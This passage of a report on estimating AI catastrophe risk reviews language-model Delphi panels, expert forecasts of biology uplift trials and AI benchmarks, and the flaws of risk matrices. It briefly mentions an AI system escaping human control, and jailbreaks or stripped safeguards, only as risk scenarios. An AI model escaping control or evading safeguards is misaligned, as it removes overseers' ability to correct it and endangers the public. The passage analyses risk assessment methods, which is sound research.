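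Decomposition is also harder for more catastrophic scenarios. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of records of breaches and software flaws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity experts have no comparable database, so they must reason about attacks that have never happened. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* nevertheless attempts a similar conversion from biological test results to risk. For an AI system escaping human control, there isn't even a baseline, because the scenario can't happen without AI.

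### Language models as panelists

Expert time is the main resource this process requires, which is why SaferAI experimented with simulated experts. Lorenz and Fritz went further in February 2026 and ran a Delphi study with language models in every role. Each of the five panelists had a persona, such as a malware specialist or a threat analyst, and another model acted as the facilitator.

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether such estimates can be accurate by using questions with known answers. On three hacking benchmarks, they hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores and asked it to predict the missing one. With the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The predictions missed by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points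 for using the average of the other scores.

Most of the panel's impressive accuracy came from knowing which AI agents were stronger. That knowledge helps predict a benchmark score, but it doesn't show that the panel can judge how a criminal group would use an AI model or how much damage would follow. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The tests also used only one round of answers, so they aren't evidence that the Delphi procedure itself makes language models more accurate.

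Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. On the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's answers differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups, A and B, differed from each other by 16.6. SaferAI's simulated experts, which used a different model and different prompts, tended to give estimates closer to those of the more cautious humans. A close match between a language model and one human panel therefore doesn't show which panel is right.

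The third repeated study was the 2018 ice-sheet panel. For 2050 with high warming, both AI panels' estimates of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120. For 2300, the two AI panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. In all three studies, the AI panels' estimates were close to the humans' where there was a known starting point. They moved further from them as the questions required more extrapolation, and catastrophe estimates require a lot of it.

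A panel of five personas is also much less varied than a panel of five people. In the repeat of SaferAI's ransomware study, personas running on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 after. Switching to a different model changed the estimates by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after. An organiser who wants a range of opinion would do better to use several companies' models than to invent more personas, and should not treat close agreement in the final round as a sign of confidence.

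The clearest benefit of an AI panel is that an organiser can rerun it cheaply. In the ransomware study, both AI panels gave strangely low figures for the size of a ransom. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The panelists' written reasoning showed that most of them had multiplied the two to get $165,000, although the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and asked it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Finding such a flaw before a human panel meets could save weeks of expert time.

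None of this validates an AI panel's estimate of a harm that nobody has observed, which is why Lorenz and Fritz call their own evidence partial. Human experts and language models have read much of the same research, so they could agree because they share a mistake. SaferAI has proposed a harder test of registering its models' predictions before an uplift study and comparing them with the result.

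## Expert forecasts that could be checked against results

Nobody can yet score the panels' estimates of an AI catastrophe. But similar groups of experts and superforecasters have predicted smaller things whose outcomes are now known, such as when a model would pass a virology test, how much chatbots would help beginners in a laboratory and how fast AI would improve at mathematics. They made large errors in both directions.

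### A capability that arrived five years early

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. The institute then described 13 capabilities that language models might gain and asked how each would change the risk. The specialists' median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

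According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the question assumed that models achieved these results in the first quarter of 2026. Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. By then, models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

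The 0.3% estimate depended partly on the mistake about timing. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5% if models pass the test, and at 0.3% overall, can't think a pass is more than 20% likely (0.3 ÷ 1.5). Once a model has passed, that person should apparently raise their overall estimate to 1.5%.

Later in 2025, after o3's result, the institute asked a second panel of 77 forecasters about a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3% again, far below 1.5%, although this question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. The second panel had a different mix of people, who may have been less worried to begin with. It also seems likely that the first panel had treated the virology test as a sign of much broader competence, and that the test looked less impressive once a model had passed it. In that case, the 1.5% was a forecast for a world with more broadly capable AI than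 existed when a model passed the test.

The first panel also estimated how much safeguards would help. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models were also proprietary, AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the law made companies selling synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. Requiring frontier models to be proprietary is demanding, because people can download an openly released model and strip out its safeguards. Together, these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk, though no result so far tests that estimate.

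### A laboratory trial that 77 people predicted

The second panel also predicted the outcome of an experiment. From June to August 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. It randomly assigned about half of them to use the leading language models, with safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people in each group completed three core tasks that model the work of building a virus.

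Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts. The trial's planners had made their own assumptions when they decided how many people to recruit:

| | Succeed with internet only | Succeed with language models too | Second figure ÷ first |
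|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters were the most accurate for both groups of novices, but even they expected the models to double the success rate. The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner.

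The virologists badly overestimated how often the novices would succeed, but they may have been the most accurate about how much language models would help. Their median forecasts imply that access to the models would multiply the success rate on the core tasks by about 1.3. Hong and colleagues estimated the same effect, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.4, when they pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model.

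These results are not strong evidence about which kind of forecaster to trust. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups, and the order of the three medians held in only just over 75% of their simulated resamples. All 77 people were also predicting the same trial, so they could all be wrong for one shared reason, as could the finance chiefs who forecast the same year's stock market.

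### What nine successes can show

Only nine people in the trial completed all three tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could therefore have changed the result. With two more successes, the language-model group would have been ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

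So the trial doesn't refute the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate, but it does refute the forecast that 27% of people with AI would succeed. If 27% had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 1 in 280. The forecast for the internet-only group could easily have missed by chance, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

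The individual tasks also give a real example of the dependence problem in step-by-step risk models. The success rates on the three core tasks were 69%, 16% and 18% with language models, and 55%, 18% and 12% without. A risk model that multiplied these rates would have predicted that 2.0% of novices with language models and 1.2% of those without would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were several times higher, at 5.2% and 6.6%. Participants who did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and they had to pass one of the tasks before they could attempt another.

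Participants with language models did do better in smaller ways. They had higher success rates on four of the trial's five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The pooled estimate for a typical task is a modest 1.4-fold improvement, and the true improvement is probably no more than 2.6-fold. That upper limit applies only to novices using the models of mid-2025.

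Newer models might do better. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing suitable materials. The reanalysis found that only 29 of them had followed a plan that could have worked. The other 27 had not, often because a model had given wrong advice. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

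Poor manual skill was therefore only part of the problem, and the result gives little reason for reassurance about current models. After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found mattered as much as they suspect, the forecasters could have overcorrected, and their forecasts could prove too low.

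*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study was small, with one cohort of 10 people and another of 47, but the contrast with the laboratory trial is large. AI seems to help beginners much more when a task only requires answering a question than when it also requires laboratory work.

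*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study that compares a pre-release model against internet access. Its organisers recruited 527 teams of non-specialists and divided them among four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and three experimental groups. Each combination has about 44 teams on average, fewer than the 76 or 77 people in each half of the 2025 trial. A comparison within one field could still miss a moderate effect if successes are rare.

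One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), wants such trials to run every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of focused work. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

### Why the outbreak estimate hardly moved

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's results and asked them again how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The researchers wrote in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but only 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

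A small change in the forecasts was reasonable. The definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. A deliberate attack would depend on motive and access to materials as well as skill, and the most dangerous attackers may already be trained. The forecasters were also estimating risk for 2028, when attackers could have models three years newer than those in the trial.

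The forecasters did think a different result would have mattered. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.3% in a scenario with no large uplift. It rose to 0.7% if, in a future trial, 25% of people succeeded with language models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. They therefore thought a fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate would only about double the risk.

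Estimates of the outbreak risk also moved closer together in the second survey. In the first, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Parry and colleagues suggest that the estimates converged because participants had seen the trial result and other people's forecasts. Participants received both at once, so there is no way to separate learning from the conformity that critics of Delphi complain about.

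### Thirty-eight questions from the 2022 tournament

The 2022 existential-risk tournament provides a broader check because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of superforecasters and experts differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

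Equal accuracy overall conceals a difference on AI. These are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
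| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Based on the Olympiad result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the pace of AI should now favour the experts by 79% to 21% (8.6 ÷ 10.9). But multiplying the four results together as if they were independent would be wrong, because a single mistaken belief, that AI would improve slowly, could have produced all of them.

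Tournament participants made the opposite error on climate technology, where they were too optimistic, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

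Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that never predicts disasters scores well until one happens, which is a serious problem for anyone using the results to judge forecasts of catastrophe.

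### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He included his own from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, some of which were badly wrong:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
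| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
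| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

His FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The median LEAP expert was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance by 2040, though the LEAP question also counted AI that substantially helped people find a solution (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

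One of Todd's explanations is that people wrongly extrapolate benchmark scores in a straight line. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will predict 10% after a further year and a half. But if the score doubles every six months, it will reach 32%. The doubling has to slow down as the score approaches 100%, but by then the first forecast is far too low. Todd also says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

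According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. This is the best evidence so far that executives' forecasts deserve attention, but it concerns what their products can do. Executives know what they are building and decide how much to spend on it, but this doesn't help them much in predicting whether an attacker will succeed or whether society will recover.

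Todd's comparison is also less systematic than the tournament report. He chose which forecasts to include, several were his own, and some of his early ones were informal. The measures overlap, because better programming models earn more revenue. He includes some results that don't fit the headline. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

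### Fast on benchmarks, slow in the laboratory

People underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests, but overestimated how many novices would succeed with its help in the laboratory. These errors are compatible because a benchmark measures what a model can do with a well-written question, while the trial measured what a beginner could get from a model and then do by hand. A novice may not know what to ask, or may miss a wrong answer. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image to one.

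The forecasters may have known about the models' high scores and assumed that users would gain most of that ability. This assumption had some basis, since o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Another possible explanation is a general tendency to overestimate. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of many kinds of interventions in social science experiments, whether or not they involve AI.

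Experts who expect dangerous capabilities too late will underestimate the near-term risk of catastrophe, while those who expect each capability to translate too easily into harm will overestimate the risk. The evidence for the first error is much stronger, since it appears across several benchmarks and groups of forecasters. The evidence for the second comes from one trial with nine successes, and the study of computer-based tasks found a large benefit. It would be a mistake to assume that the two errors cancel out.

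### What a good short-term record is worth

In the tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Relying on the most accurate forecasters would therefore not consistently raise or lower the estimate of extinction risk. In the trial study, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a lower outbreak risk than the full panel, 0.18% against 0.3%, but the group was very small and individual views varied enormously.

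Waiting to see whether a rare event happens also does little to show which forecast is more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, the two figures from the 2025 study. A year without an epidemic favours the first expert by a factor of only 1.012 (99.7% ÷ 98.5%). If the risks stayed constant, it would take about 250 epidemic-free years to favour the first expert by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the second by 5 to 1, but that evidence would come too late for the forecast to serve its main purpose.

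Researchers have tested some long-range forecasts on easier subjects than AI catastrophe. *Long range subjective probability* uses predictions from 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, which researchers could not fully score until 2022. The study chose slow-moving subjects with familiar causes to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Skill on those questions would be encouraging, but a catastrophe caused by a new technology would not be slow-moving or have familiar causes.

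Short-term results are more useful for testing the assumptions behind a catastrophe estimate. An expert whose estimate depended on 30% of novices succeeding with only the internet now has a reason to lower it, and one who expected models to match virologists only after 2030 has a reason to raise it. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

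## Risk scores, matrices and heat maps

Researchers could check the forecasts of benchmark scores and laboratory results because the forecasters gave specific numbers. Managers who assess a company's risks often use ratings instead. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, multiply the two ratings and colour the result green, amber or red.

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes the usual steps for making a risk matrix in the oil industry. Somebody first chooses the number of rows, columns and colours, most often five rows and five columns. The group then lists what could go wrong, estimates the probability and consequence of each outcome, puts each one in a cell and ranks them by score. This usually happens in a joint meeting of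 the company, its contractors and its partners.

A risk's colour on a matrix often determines how an organisation responds to it. In workplace safety, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, green generally means the risk is tolerable and red means it is not. Yellow means the organisation should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable before deciding. The preferred practice is to treat the colours as an aid to judgement, but most oil companies have a policy that every red risk requires action.

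### A $90 billion risk that comes out green

Suppose a company uses these hypothetical bands:

| Rating | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 10% to 40% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 40% to 80% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over $1 billion |

Scores below 6 are green, scores from 6 to 14 are amber, and scores of 15 or more are red. The managers consider two things that a new AI system might do over its lifetime, which are to set off a worldwide financial collapse and to leak customer records:

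| | Financial collapse | Data leak |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9% | 60% |
| Loss | $10 trillion | $50 million |
| Likelihood × impact | 1 × 5 | 4 × 3 |
| Score | 5 (green) | 12 (amber) |
| Expected loss | $90 billion | $30 million |

The expected loss from the collapse is 3,000 times larger, yet the leak gets the higher score and the more urgent colour, even though everyone in the meeting applied the bands correctly. A likelihood rating of 1 limits the score to 5, so any risk with a probability below 1% stays green, however severe it is. Human extinction by 2100, to which the superforecasters gave a probability of 0.38%, would be green.

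The result also depends heavily on where the bands begin and end. If the lowest likelihood band ended at 0.5% instead of 1%, the collapse would score 2 × 5 = 10 and turn amber. Thomas and colleagues similarly found that small changes in the width of the bands sometimes reordered the risks.

The score is also a poor guide to spending. If the company cut the probability of the collapse from 0.9% to 0.1%, expected losses would fall by $80 billion, but the score would still be 5.

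### Why multiplying ranks is unsound

A rating from 1 to 5 gives the order of the bands but not the distance between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication is undefined for such scales. The words "high" and "moderate" can't be multiplied, but when they are replaced with 3 and 2, the product of 6 can be mistaken for a measurement. In the example above, the impact ratings of 5 and 3 differ by a factor of 1.7, while the losses differ by a factor of 200,000.

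Reversing the numbering of the bands can change how risks rank, even though the direction is only a convention. Five of the 30 petroleum papers that Thomas and colleagues examined gave the lowest number to the most likely or most serious band. If 1 is the worst rating and 5 the mildest, the financial collapse scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the data leak scores 2 × 3 = 6. Because the lowest score is now the worst, the collapse moves to the top of the list, although its probability, loss and bands are unchanged.

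Some organisations add the ratings instead of multiplying them, which can change the priorities. A risk rated 1 and 5 ranks above one rated 2 and 3 when the ratings are added (6 against 5), but below it when they are multiplied (5 against 6). *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) incorrectly states that both methods produce the same priorities.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix whose scores weight consequence at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4. A catastrophe that will "almost never" happen and a marginal harm that is "highly likely" both score 2.8. Wall found no explanation for the weights. He also argues that the matrix's colours mean nothing unless the decision-maker chose them, because probability and consequence alone don't show how strongly that person wants to avoid an outcome.

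### Cox's results

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined these complaints mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. Another is that it can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

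Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency band. The severity of the one-ounce leak counts as negligible, so its overall risk is medium. The severity of the ten-pound leak counts as at least marginal, so its overall risk is high. But the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

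Cox's starkest case needs only two rows and two columns. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard that is high on both scales is a high risk, a hazard that is high on one is a medium risk, and the rest are low. Now suppose that more severe hazards are always less frequent, so that

frequency = 0.75 − severity

Here are two hazards that fit this rule:

| Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
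|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.6 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |

The medium risk is smaller than the low one, and the same is true of every pair of hazards on this line that get different ratings. A hazard on the line is rated low only if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, which gives a product of at least 0.125, and every medium hazard has a product below 0.125. Tossing a coin would put about half of those pairs in the right order, which is why Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless".

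Large disasters are generally rarer than small ones, partly because people work harder to prevent them, so the negative relationship between frequency and severity in Cox's example is realistic. Talbot fairly replies that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix, but the same kind of error occurred in the five-by-five matrix that showed a financial collapse in green.

A test on real data provides a better reply. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, rated 12 infections that Canadian patients could have caught from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a negative correlation of −0.81, as Cox's argument requires. The largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest, but the matrix didn't put any of the 12 infections in the wrong order. The researchers found reversals only after adding four invented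 hazards that fitted the general pattern.

This suggests that reversed rankings may be less common in practice than Cox's example implies. But it is only one data set, and blood services had already removed the worst dangers from it. People rating AI catastrophes would be rating the kind of hazard that was missing.

### Why better colouring is not enough

On a graph of probability against impact, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical borders, so these curves cut across the cells, and no choice of cell colours can match the curves exactly.

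Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains what Cox thought could be saved. He set three conditions:

1. Every red risk should be larger than every green one.
2. A small increase in probability and impact should not turn a green risk red without its passing through another colour.
3. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends.

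A three-by-three matrix with three colours can satisfy these conditions in only one way. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other cells are yellow.

The bottom row of the matrix holds the least likely events, whatever their impact. The whole row has to be green, or low risk, because it includes events with almost no chance of happening. If the three likelihood bands are equally wide, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is also green. Even a carefully coloured matrix can therefore rate a potential catastrophe as low risk if its lowest likelihood band is too broad.

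Most of the matrices that Thomas and colleagues studied did not meet these conditions. They searched a library of petroleum papers and got 527 results. They excluded the 120 published before 2000 and kept the 68 that both recommended risk matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. After they removed repeated examples, 30 remained. Most of these used colours inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones. None of the papers gave enough figures to measure how badly its matrix distorted the risks.

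*The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same kind of sample, criticises the papers for not discussing other methods or the disadvantages of matrices. This is unsurprising, because the sample included only papers that promoted matrices. The colouring errors are more revealing, because people chose to publish these examples as good practice.

### How people choose the ratings

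Many matrices label the likelihood bands with words such as "unlikely" instead of probabilities. David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret such words in sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel defines "very likely" as a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In an experiment published in 2009 and a 24-country study published in 2014, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and they disagreed widely with one another. Printing the numerical range next to each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the panel's definitions and to one another.

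Professionals also use the same probability words to mean different things. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, cite evidence that intelligence analysts have used "serious possibility" for anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Two managers who both call a disaster "unlikely" may therefore have very different probabilities in mind, and they won't discover this if they record only the word.

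Managers also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith, 2009) found that likelihood ratings in matrices from industry clustered in the middle, while consequence ratings were systematically too high. Krisper suggests adding a level beyond the most extreme one people are meant to use, so that avoiding the end distorts the ratings less.

The tendency to choose middle scores could accidentally help when the risk is a rare catastrophe. If the managers had rated the financial collapse 2 for likelihood instead of 1, it would have been amber. But Wall reports that people treat probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero, which would push the rating back down, so assessors should not rely on these errors to cancel out.

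The order in which people speak also affects the ratings. In an informal meeting, the first rating anchors the ones that follow, and if it comes from the most senior person, disagreeing is also socially harder. In the 1971 Delphi experiment, panellists moved towards a false group rating even though they answered by questionnaire. The effect is probably stronger when people have just heard the chief executive give a rating in person. Asking everyone to write down their ratings before anyone speaks would remove most of this effect and take about five minutes.

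Even an honest, independent rating loses information in the top band, because that band usually has no upper limit. Thomas and colleagues describe a matrix in which "catastrophic" means any loss above $20 million, so a $21 million loss gets the same rating as a $50 billion one, roughly what the 2010 Macondo oil spill cost BP. Wolters Kluwer publishes a similar criticism of a severity table from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, which puts one or two deaths in the same top category as mass casualties. The top level of the severity scale in the 272-expert Delphi study starts at a million deaths, so the scale doesn't distinguish a million deaths from extinction.

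### How readers understand a matrix

The people who fill in a matrix are often not those who use it to make decisions. Sutherland and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether members of the British public could understand matrices modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of dangers to the country.

The register's likelihood bands were under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25% and over 25%. Each step up is one cell on the matrix but means a probability about five times higher. Reducing a risk from 25% to 5% removes 20 percentage points, while reducing one from 1% to 0.2% removes 0.8. A reader who counts cells will think the two improvements are equal.

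In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw hypothetical flood risks presented as a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks had the larger drop in likelihood. The average scores were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the square cells, 7.75 for the growing cells and 7.21 for the text. Only the average for the growing cells was significantly higher than that for the text, and the difference was small.

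The second experiment, with 1,273 different people, also varied the labels and the position of the key:

| Change of layout | Average score before (out of 18) | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Label the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 | 7.61 | 10.39 |
| Use growing cells instead of the standard ones | 9.11 | 9.28 |
| Move the key onto the axes of a standard matrix | 9.02 | 9.20 |
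| Move the key onto the axes of a matrix with growing cells | 8.85 | 9.68 |

The labels made by far the biggest difference. Some of the improvement came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which readers could answer directly from the new labels. But the benefit remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. The evidence for the other changes is weaker. Growing cells were not significantly better than standard ones in either experiment, and moving the key had no clear effect overall.

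All the participants in the second experiment had been told that each level was five times the one below, but those who saw labels from 1 to 5 still got fewer than half of the questions right. With all three changes together, the average was only 11.05. The participants were members of the public, most with no experience of matrices, so managers might do better. But technical training doesn't solve the problem. In a survey of professional ecologists that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when each step on the scale multiplied the value.

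Colour can mislead readers too. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. The most numerate people showed this bias most strongly, and they are also the most likely to use matrices at work. The researchers recommend leaving out colour when the aim is to inform people instead of persuading them. Few companies are likely to take that advice, because heat maps depend on colour.

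### The case for matrices

Talbot, who sells risk assessment software, accepts nearly all of Cox's criticisms but still recommends matrices because they are quick, prompt debate in meetings, and let a board see many risks at once. He thinks the debate is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. In his view, a matrix only has to separate risks that need attention now from those that can wait, and it hardly matters whether a risk comes third or fourth.

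Talbot illustrates the value of discussion with a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The assessors first think a member of staff is unlikely to slip and be hurt, but they raise the rating after checking the records and finding more than seven such accidents in ten years. The example is plausible, but the rating changed because of the records, which the group could have checked without a matrix. Talbot also notes that the company should probably just call a plumber, whatever the rating.

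His most useful advice is to define a risk before rating it. He wants the definition to name the consequence, the asset at risk, the source of the danger and the event, because nobody can sensibly rate "terrorism" or "climate change" as a single risk. The same is true of "AI misuse", since a manager thinking of phishing emails and one thinking of engineered viruses will give very different ratings, and both could be right.

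There is some evidence that matrices help people understand risks. In the second British experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 14.0 of 24 questions correctly, compared with 12.9 for those who read text. But Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices lead to better risk management decisions.

Talbot's defence works fairly well for kitchens and data leaks, where a wrong rating means somebody fixes the problem a few months late, but much less well for catastrophes. Sorting risks by urgency is only safe if the dangerous ones are rated urgent, and the usual bands put rare disasters in the category that managers are least likely to revisit.

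### Repairing the scale

The simplest way to fix the arithmetic is to make each band ten times the one below it on both axes and *add* the ranks. Adding then works because each extra point multiplies the probability or the loss by ten. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives quantitative examples with bands of this width. It also requires each axis to cover the full range of outcomes that people consider possible, which deals with the open-ended top band.

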